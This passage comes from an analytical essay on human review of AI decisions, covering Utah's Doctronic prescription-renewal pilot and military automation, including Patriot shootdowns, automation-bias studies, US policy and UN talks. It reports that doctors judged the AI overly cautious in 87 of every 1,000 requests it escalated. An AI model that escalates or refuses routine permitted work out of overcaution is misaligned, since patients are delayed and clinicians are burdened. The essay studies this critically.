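### Utah's prescription renewals

Utah is testing a plan that combines several of these designs and reduces human review in stages. Doctronic, a telehealth company, runs an AI system that renews prescriptions for patients with chronic conditions. State law normally reserves this task for licensed professionals, but a 2024 law lets Utah's AI office suspend such rules for limited trials. Utah and Doctronic signed their agreement in October 2025, and the state announced the programme on 6 January 2026.

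A patient proves her identity and photographs her pill bottle, and the software checks the prescription against a national pharmacy database. It then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illnesses and laboratory tests. If everything fits the clinical guidelines, it renews the drug for 30, 60 or 90 days. It is not allowed to start a new drug or change a dose. According to *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* in Becker's Hospital Review, the company charges $4 per renewal, and the programme excludes injectables and drugs for pain management and ADHD. The list of 192 permitted drugs includes ibuprofen, so the pain exclusion evidently covers only painkillers that people commonly abuse.

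The plan for human review, set out in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), has three phases:

| Phase | Patients | Doctor's review |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every decision, before the prescription goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards |
| Three | All later patients | 5% to 10% of renewals each month |

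In all phases, the software must refer a case to a doctor if it is complex, contains conflicting information or falls outside the guidelines. Patients can ask for a doctor at any point. Pharmacists can see when an AI issued a renewal and can refer it to one of Doctronic's doctors. These rules address some weaknesses of selective review, because patients and pharmacists can challenge decisions the software did not refer, and a random sample may reveal errors that everyone missed.

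Becker's Hospital Review, citing Politico, instead describes phase one as a review of the first 250 prescriptions in each class of medication. The state's list has nine classes, so that would mean 2,250 checks, while the agreement requires checks for only 250 patients in total. If those patients' requests were spread evenly over the 192 drugs, doctors would see only one or two for each drug, including each blood thinner. Even if they found no dangerous renewals among 250, the true rate could be as high as 1.2%.

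The agreement also partly addresses the problem of liability sinks. Utah will not discipline a clinician just because her name is on a renewal that the AI authorised, and an injured patient can still sue. Doctronic has malpractice insurance for the AI. But TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that Michelle Mello of Stanford finds the contract unclear about the company's accountability if the AI's errors injure patients.

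### What the 99.2% measured

Doctronic told the state that its AI's treatment plans matched those of doctors in 99.2% of cases. The figure comes from a study of 500 urgent-care telehealth consultations, not from prescription renewals. Renewing a prescription requires noticing what has changed since another doctor wrote it, which is a different task from working out what is wrong with an urgent-care patient today.

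The AI and the doctors agreed on the most likely diagnosis in only 81% of the same cases. So in at least 18%, their treatment plans counted as matching even though their diagnoses differed. That may be reasonable, since many minor illnesses need the same rest and fluids, but it means that matching treatment plans, which happened in 99.2% of cases, is an easy test to pass. The AI and the doctors could also agree and both be wrong. The company's scientists wrote the paper, and KSL, a Utah news outlet, reports that nobody had independently reviewed it. Eric Bressman of the University of Pennsylvania told KSL that Utah should have required data on renewals before the programme began.

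### The medical board's objection

Eleven members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter on 20 April 2026 recommending that the state suspend the programme immediately. They wrote that they had learned of it only after it was running. They also wrote that renewals are not routine, because each one requires deciding whether the drug is still safe, effective and correctly dosed. Alan Smith, who chairs the board, gave KSL the example of a patient on blood thinners who develops a stomach ulcer.

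That patient is another broken-leg case. If she mentions her ulcer, the AI may well escalate her request. If she doesn't know she has one, a doctor who renews the drug without seeing her won't find out either. Doctronic's proposal says that clinicians often renew prescriptions without contact with the patient. The board's argument is strongest against renewals that replace a proper consultation, and the agreement limits how many renewals a patient can have before seeing a clinician again.

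The state refused to suspend the programme. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) argued that the programme already met the standard of care because a doctor was still reviewing every renewal. This answered the immediate concern but not the objection to phases two and three, in which the AI would act before any doctor reviewed the renewal. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy has since set up a joint working group with the board. Its *Policy Memorandum* (2026) also considered whether to require that the AI have access to the patient's existing health record.

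### Results after five months

The state published results for the first five months in May. It gave percentages, which work out as follows for every 1,000 requests:

| AI's output | Requests | Doctor agreed | Doctor disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renew the prescription | 720 | 655 | 65 (wanted more information) |
| Escalate to a doctor | 280 | 193 | 87 (thought the AI overly cautious) |

A second doctor looked at the renewals that the first had questioned. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that 97% of the AI's recommended renewals were approved by at least one doctor. The original rate was 91%, and a second look at only the disagreements could raise it but never lower it. If second doctors had also checked a sample of the approved renewals, they would probably have questioned some of those.

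That still left about 22 renewals per 1,000 requests that neither doctor approved. They were not necessarily dangerous, and the state says the disagreements reported to it early in the pilot carried at most minor-to-moderate risk. But in phase three such renewals would go straight to the pharmacy, and a 10% sample would include only about two of the 22. Rarer errors are even harder to find. If one renewal in 1,000 were dangerous, a monthly sample of 100 would have a 90% chance of containing none.

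The results also give a rough idea of how much work phase three could save. Doctors would see the 280 escalated requests and 36 to 72 sampled renewals, or about a third of the total. Escalated cases probably take longer to review, so the saving in time would probably be smaller than the drop in cases. Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder of Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more requests. This would reduce escalations but could also let more bad renewals through. According to TechTarget, the state's AI office says that "overcaution is appropriate and welcome" in a new system.

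All the reviewing doctors worked with Doctronic, and the sample was small. The state has begun an independent review. About three months after launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's status page for the pilot, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, reported no serious safety incidents but said outside testers had found weaknesses that someone could exploit deliberately. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits because it planned to measure most of them in later phases.

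### Acne treatment and the position today

In October 2026 Utah went further and allowed an AI to write first prescriptions. Adults with mild or moderate acne photograph their faces with an app from Nolla Health, and the software chooses among eight creams and gels. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reports that a doctor reviews every prescription for the first 100 patients before it goes out. For the next 400 patients, a doctor reviews every prescription afterwards, in weekly batches. After that, a doctor will check at least 10% each month.

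Less review is easier to justify for acne creams, whose usual side effects are redness, dryness and peeling, than for blood thinners. Under Chow's rule, because errors with the creams do less harm, the system should tolerate more uncertainty before asking a doctor. Yet Utah's minimum for monthly checks is 10% for the creams and 5% for Doctronic's list. The state may have become more careful after the dispute with the medical board. Nolla met the board before its programme started, and a doctor chosen by the board will oversee the reviews.

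Utah approved two other programmes at the same time. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes one from August AI, which will renew existing prescriptions and screen patients for suicidal thoughts, and one from Expect Fitness, which will draft exercise plans for pelvic floor problems. Both begin with human review of each case and, according to HealthDay, need written approval before reducing that review.

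Doctronic's programme has continued, but HealthDay says the state removed two drugs from its list, and KSL reports that a drug for irregular heartbeats was among those removed. News stories in January 2026 had presented the programme as AI renewing prescriptions without doctors. In October 2026, Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026), a Hungarian news report, still described a doctor approving every renewal before it reached the pharmacy.

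Doctronic has a strong financial reason to want the next phase. If a doctor's time costs $120 an hour, a two-minute review uses up the whole $4 fee. The company could raise the fee or make reviews faster, but at $4 it probably cannot pay for a careful human check of every renewal. The state's AI office has to decide when the evidence justifies fewer checks, and it can cancel the agreement at any time.

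## The same conflict in military decisions

Utah can take months to decide how much human review its prescription software needs, and a doctor can usually take another minute to consider a renewal. An air-defence crew, however, may have to respond to an incoming missile before they have time to check the computer's information about it.

Suppose a radar detects a missile 60 kilometres away, travelling at one kilometre a second, and the crew must launch an interceptor at least 20 seconds before impact. They have 40 seconds to decide. They can confirm the computer's identification if that takes 30 seconds, but not if it takes 50. A hospital with a long queue can hire another radiologist, but adding operators wouldn't extend the crew's 40 seconds.

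If an operator does nothing before the deadline, the result depends on the level of control. If she has to approve each launch, the battery stays undefended. If the system launches unless she stops it, it may kill the crew of an aircraft that the computer has misidentified. Patriot, an American air-defence system, can operate either way.

### Three mistaken shootdowns

In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. According to the British military inquiry, the operators had about one minute to decide whether to fire. They sent the aircraft an electronic identification request and got no reply. Some of their communications equipment had not arrived, so they lacked a full picture of the airspace.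 The Army had also trained them to react quickly and trust the system. The inquiry found that the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft if they had waited.

Less than two weeks later, another Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes the two accidents as a cascade of human and machine failures. An error in an automated decision aid started the cascade, and an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings made it easier.

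The missile crew that shot down the Tornado could have held its fire but had very little basis for doing so. Without a radio link, the crew could not find out whose aircraft was on the screen in the minute it had, although that was enough time to cancel a launch. Better communications would probably have helped more than a firmer right to overrule the computer.

They also faced an unfavourable base rate. The Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, later pointed out that Patriot batteries could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times during the war. If a system misreads one observation in a million, five million observations will produce about five false alarms. When the enemy has few missiles of the type the system is looking for, most alarms may be false even though the system is almost always right.

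An operator can also kill people by overruling a system. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, with 290 people on board. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin write in *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) that the ship's combat system had correctly identified a civilian airliner and that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. The US investigation made the narrower finding that the system's data showed the aircraft climbing while crew members reported it descending.

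A military could let operators stop an attack but not order one that contradicts the system's identification of the target. That rule would have allowed the Patriot crew to spare the Tornado, and it might have protected the airliner if the system had clearly labelled it as civilian. But it would occasionally prevent operators from attacking a hostile aircraft that the system had mistaken for a friendly one.

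### Seven seconds to identify an aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn tested how people use advice in a simplified version of this task. They recruited about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries: Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. Participants learned to tell their own side's aircraft from the enemy's by the shape of the wings and tail, then practised five times with feedback.

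In each of the next ten rounds, participants had seven or ten seconds to identify a partly hidden aircraft. After they answered, an AI or a human analyst usually made a recommendation, and they could keep or change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was right and whether they described it as extensively tested or still in testing.

Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. The advice was right or wrong at random, so it should have contradicted them about half the time. That means they switched in nearly half of the disagreements. With an AI adviser, the predicted rate of switching was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those in the middle and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they understand.

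Switching is an imperfect measure of automation bias, because a participant who switches after good advice has done the right thing. The participants also got only 53% of the practice rounds right, compared with 50% expected from guessing. Someone who can barely do a task has good reason to listen to an adviser that has supposedly passed extensive tests. The study is therefore better evidence of how people treat advice when they don't know what to do than of how a trained operator would treat it.

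### The repeat at West Point

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with the 702 people in the earlier sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They looked for automation bias in the easier rounds, where participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the AI's answer.

| | Comparable public | Cadets |
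|---|---|---|
| Practice rounds answered correctly | 52% | 77% |
| Easier rounds with AI advice | 1,592 | 516 |
| Switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice | 143 (9.0%) | 20 (3.9%) |
| Did not switch when the AI was right | 718 (45.1%) | 229 (44.4%) |

Kahn and colleagues call the last row algorithm aversion, and conclude that the cadets were less prone than the public to follow bad advice but just as reluctant to follow good advice. The second conclusion is doubtful. The cadets played 1,180 easier rounds and got AI advice in about 44% of all rounds. At that rate, they would have got advice in roughly 520 of the easier rounds, so the 516 in the table seem to include those in which the AI agreed with the cadet. If so, a cadet who kept a correct answer after the AI agreed with it is counted as having rejected good advice.

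The AI was right in only about half of the rounds, so this figure could hardly have exceeded 50% for either group. If the cadets did as well as they had in practice, their own answers were already right in about 200 of the roughly 260 rounds with correct advice, and they had no reason to change them. The 44.4% is therefore poor evidence that cadets distrust AI.

The result on bad advice holds up better. When Kahn and colleagues analysed only rounds with wrong advice and adjusted for practice scores, age, sex and attitudes to AI, the predicted rate of following it was 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public. Cadets also switched more often when told that the adviser was well tested (8.5% of rounds versus 4.6%), but whether the adviser was an AI or a human made little difference.

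Military training may explain this, but the study can't isolate its effect. The cadets were much better at the task, and five practice rounds give only a crude adjustment for skill. They also took the survey three years after the public did, when AI was far more familiar. Fewer than half of the invited cadets completed it.

No participant was tired, in danger or responsible for anyone's life. A cadet who rejects bad advice in a classroom survey may behave differently after ten hours on duty, when the screen shows a missile coming towards her. Participants also identified the aircraft themselves before they saw any advice, while the Patriot crew started from the computer's classification. Each participant worked alone, with no commander's orders or standard procedure requiring them to follow the machine.

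### The argument for moving control upstream

If operators have too little time to judge individual cases, a military could focus on earlier decisions. Michael Santoro, a professor of management, argues in an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point that last-minute human override is least reliable when people most want it. As stakes and time pressure rise, he says, the operator has less information, more stress and fewer chances to correct a mistake.

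Santoro gives the example of a soldier in a combat zone where intelligence has linked a threat to a white van, but most white vans are harmless. The soldier has to judge from the van's movements, its timing and how its behaviour compares with local habits. Santoro argues that if such cues are systematic enough to guide a soldier, a model can in principle use them too, and that if they are not, the soldier is relying on intuition under stress. He responds similarly to the objection that every battle is new, arguing that a situation too unusual for a model trained on extensive data may also be too unusual for one exhausted person.

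Any way of choosing targets has to trade missed threats against attacks on innocent people. Santoro wants commanders to settle that trade-off in advance, through doctrine and rules of engagement, and build it into the system. Operators would then watch the whole system for signs that it was going wrong, rather than second-guess each decision.

The break-even formula gives his argument some support. Suppose an operator under pressure catches 20% of the system's errors and wrongly overrules 5% of its correct outputs. Her veto reduces errors only if the system is wrong more than 20% of the time. The threshold for the radiologist in the earlier example was 3.2%. But if attacking civilians is ten times as bad as letting a threat go, her power to cancel attacks is worth keeping once more than about 2.4% of the system's chosen targets are wrong. Commanders who set the trade-off in advance, as Santoro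 recommends, might therefore decide to keep the veto.

His reply about new situations also doesn't address Meehl's broken-leg case, in which a person knows a relevant fact that the system lacks. A soldier who has just heard on the radio that a white van is evacuating wounded children doesn't need intuition to know she should hold fire. Santoro is explicitly criticising overrides by operators who know no more than the system does, and his case against those is much stronger.

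He proposes giving operators the kind of monitoring job that Bainbridge thought people do badly. Kahn and colleagues cite a review in which people made more automation-bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. An operator who has watched a system make 200 correct decisions may well not notice when its decisions start to drift.

### Replies from accountability, law and escalation

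One objection to Santoro is that nobody may be held responsible for a wrongful attack if no person chose the target. He replies that armed forces already distinguish honest mistakes from negligence and intentional wrongdoing, and could apply the same distinctions to the engineers, buyers and commanders behind an AI system. That is reasonable in principle, but an investigator would have to trace one death back through years of design decisions, many of them secret, and each person involved could plausibly blame another.

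Keeping an operator at the console doesn't solve this problem if she has no real chance to prevent the error. She would be the military equivalent of the clinician whom Lawton and colleagues call a liability sink. Someone should be held responsible for the loss of the Tornado, but the people who deployed the battery without full communications had more control over the outcome than the crew did in that minute.

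News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) sets out the main duties under the laws of war: armed forces must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions to protect them. The person who activates an autonomous weapon may not know exactly what, when or where it will strike, and the International Committee of the Red Cross warns that this unpredictability makes the rules hard to follow.

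Proportionality is particularly hard to settle in advance because it compares the expected harm to civilians with the military advantage of a particular attack. It may be lawful to attack an ammunition truck on an empty road but unlawful ten minutes later, when the truck is beside a school bus. Designers can program an autonomous weapon to hold fire near buses, but they can't list everything that might change the balance. Commanders could limit the problem by using such weapons only where civilians are very unlikely to be present, such as over open sea against incoming missiles.

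Speed may also increase the risk of escalation. Kahn and colleagues mention accidents, miscalculation and inadvertent escalation as dangers of relying on AI. If an automatic system shoots down a foreign aircraft by mistake during a crisis, and the other side's system responds automatically, the two governments may be fighting before either learns about the error. A human check could then be useful because it delays the response by several minutes. But people can escalate by mistake too, as the Vincennes shows, and a defence that reliably stops missiles may reduce the pressure to retaliate.

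The argument from speed is also much weaker for planned air strikes than for missile defence. Kahn and colleagues report that 20 people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using the AI-based Maven Smart System, matched a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had needed more than 2,000 support staff. For the same number of targets, each target would get about 1% of the staff time it got then. Commanders could spend some of the saved time on checking, since an airfield can still be struck an hour later.

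### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The current version, from January 2023, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." The Pentagon also requires that the weapons perform reliably under realistic conditions and that their users follow the law of war.

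The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* requires much less than a human veto over each strike. A commander who switches on a defensive system for one hour, in an area she knows to be free of friendly aircraft, has exercised judgement over the use of force even if nobody approves the individual launches. The directive does not specify what level of judgement is appropriate. It normally requires senior officials to review autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, but exempts some supervised systems that defend bases and vehicles against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle. It does not cover cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms or mines.

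On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. Senator Ruben Gallego's office quotes the order as aiming to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". In a letter to the defence secretary, Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would protect soldiers and allies if the revision shortened testing or limited operators' judgement. The deadline was 3 September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December, so the 2023 text is probably still in force.

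The US military revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 without announcing it, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report. In the revised doctrine, the military expects to move from systems in which a human initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The doctrine also states that the speed of future warfare and rivals' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. Both statements can be true, since the doctrine's new chapter is about the future.

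The Pentagon has also resisted limits set by its suppliers. The AI company Anthropic wanted its contract to rule out fully autonomous weapons, while Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth insisted that the Pentagon be free to use the company's AI in any way it considered lawful (Associated Press, *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). In October, Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command. Officials set deadlines for it on 2 December, according to Vincent's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026).

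### What the UN talks produced

Countries have discussed international rules for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. A group of government experts adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript. ThePrint reported that a draft under discussion in March called for "context appropriate human judgment and control". Like the American directive, that wording does not require a human decision on every target.

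The treaty's review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (News, 2026) reports that countries gave the experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding. The countries did not agree to negotiate a binding treaty, which UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted them to conclude by the end of 2026.

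Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that around 100 countries supported binding rules within a fairly short time, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach. The treaty governing the talks has 128 parties and works by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. The existing laws of war still apply to autonomous weapons, but no treaty yet specifies how much control a human must have over them.

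### Where public support drops

Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*, surveyed 9,000 people in January 2026, with 1,000 each in China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents rated six military uses of AI from 1 (not at all appropriate) to 7 (completely appropriate):

| Role of the AI | Non-lethal use | Lethal use |
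|---|---|---|
| Decision support | Finding enemy supply routes in satellite images | Identifying possible targets for future air strikes |
| Human in the loop | Recommending safe evacuation routes | Suggesting attack options during combat |
| Autonomous | Controlling drones that disrupt enemy communications | Detecting and destroying enemy units without human intervention |

In every country, people rated the non-lethal uses higher on average than the lethal ones and gave the autonomous lethal system the lowest rating. However, that system's average fell below the midpoint of the 1-to-7 scale only in the United Kingdom, at 3.89. (The paper gives the midpoint as 3.5, but it is 4.) Among the lethal uses, support fell as automation increased, while the three non-lethal uses got fairly similar ratings.

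Respondents who believed that machines should never make life-and-death decisions were less supportive of the autonomous lethal system, but this belief was almost unrelated to their support for the six uses taken together. Respondents' views of how much AI benefits society best predicted their overall support. Those who saw more risks in AI were slightly more supportive of its military use, perhaps because they feared what rivals would do with it.

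Describing the autonomous lethal system as a "defense system" probably raised support for it. The survey also didn't ask about a weapon that fires unless an operator stops it, which is the arrangement that matters most for override. In both the decision-support and the human-in-the-loop questions, the AI only advises, and in the autonomous one nobody intervenes. Americans are far more comfortable with medical AI when a doctor can overrule it, but this survey can't show whether a similar power would reassure people about weapons.

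### How war differs from medicine

| | Medicine | War |
|---|---|---|
| Time to check | Usually minutes or more | Sometimes under a minute in missile defence, often hours for planned strikes |
| Adversary | A disease does not study the software | An enemy can learn to deceive or overwhelm the system |
| Discovery of errors | Follow-up reveals some of them | Many may stay hidden, especially in enemy territory |
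| Reversal | Sometimes possible, as when a doctor stops a drug | Almost never possible after a strike |
| Consent | Patients usually agree to treatment, though not always to AI | Civilians have not agreed to the risk |

Several designs that work in hospitals work less well against an adversary. An enemy will look for disguises that make the system confidently wrong, and under selective review those cases never reach a human. Auditing past decisions also does little to show how the system will handle a new trick.

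An enemy can also exploit the human override by sending more weapons than an operator can respond to in time. If she needs ten seconds to approve each launch and 50 drones arrive together, she needs more than eight minutes to deal with them all. Militaries therefore have a reason to automate defence against large attacks even when they trust their operators' judgement. Hospitals can also have a sudden rush of patients, but nobody plans it to overwhelm the radiologist.

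Hospitals can estimate how often clinicians are right to overrule AI by rereading scans and following up patients. After a strike in enemy territory, though, the attacker may never learn who was in the van. Investigators looked closely at the Tornado case, partly because the victims were allies whose government demanded an explanation. A News notes that even when the public learns of a wrongful attack, the available information does not always show how much a human was involved. Without that information, a military can't tell whether its operators' vetoes prevent more errors than they cause.

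A strike is irreversible, so reviewing it afterwards can improve later decisions but can't help the people it hit. This favours checking before an attack wherever waiting is safe. A soldier who lets the white van pass may be able to stop it at the next checkpoint. If the missile was real, the Patriot crew had no later chance to stop it, so holding fire could have been as irreversible as launching.

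Consent also affects how much public opinion should count. A person who tells Pew what she wants from medical AI may one day be the patient, and would then share in its benefits and its errors. People who approve of an automatic weapon are mostly thinking of one that defends them. The civilians it might hit by mistake usually live in another country, have no vote on how it works and can't ask for a human to review their case.
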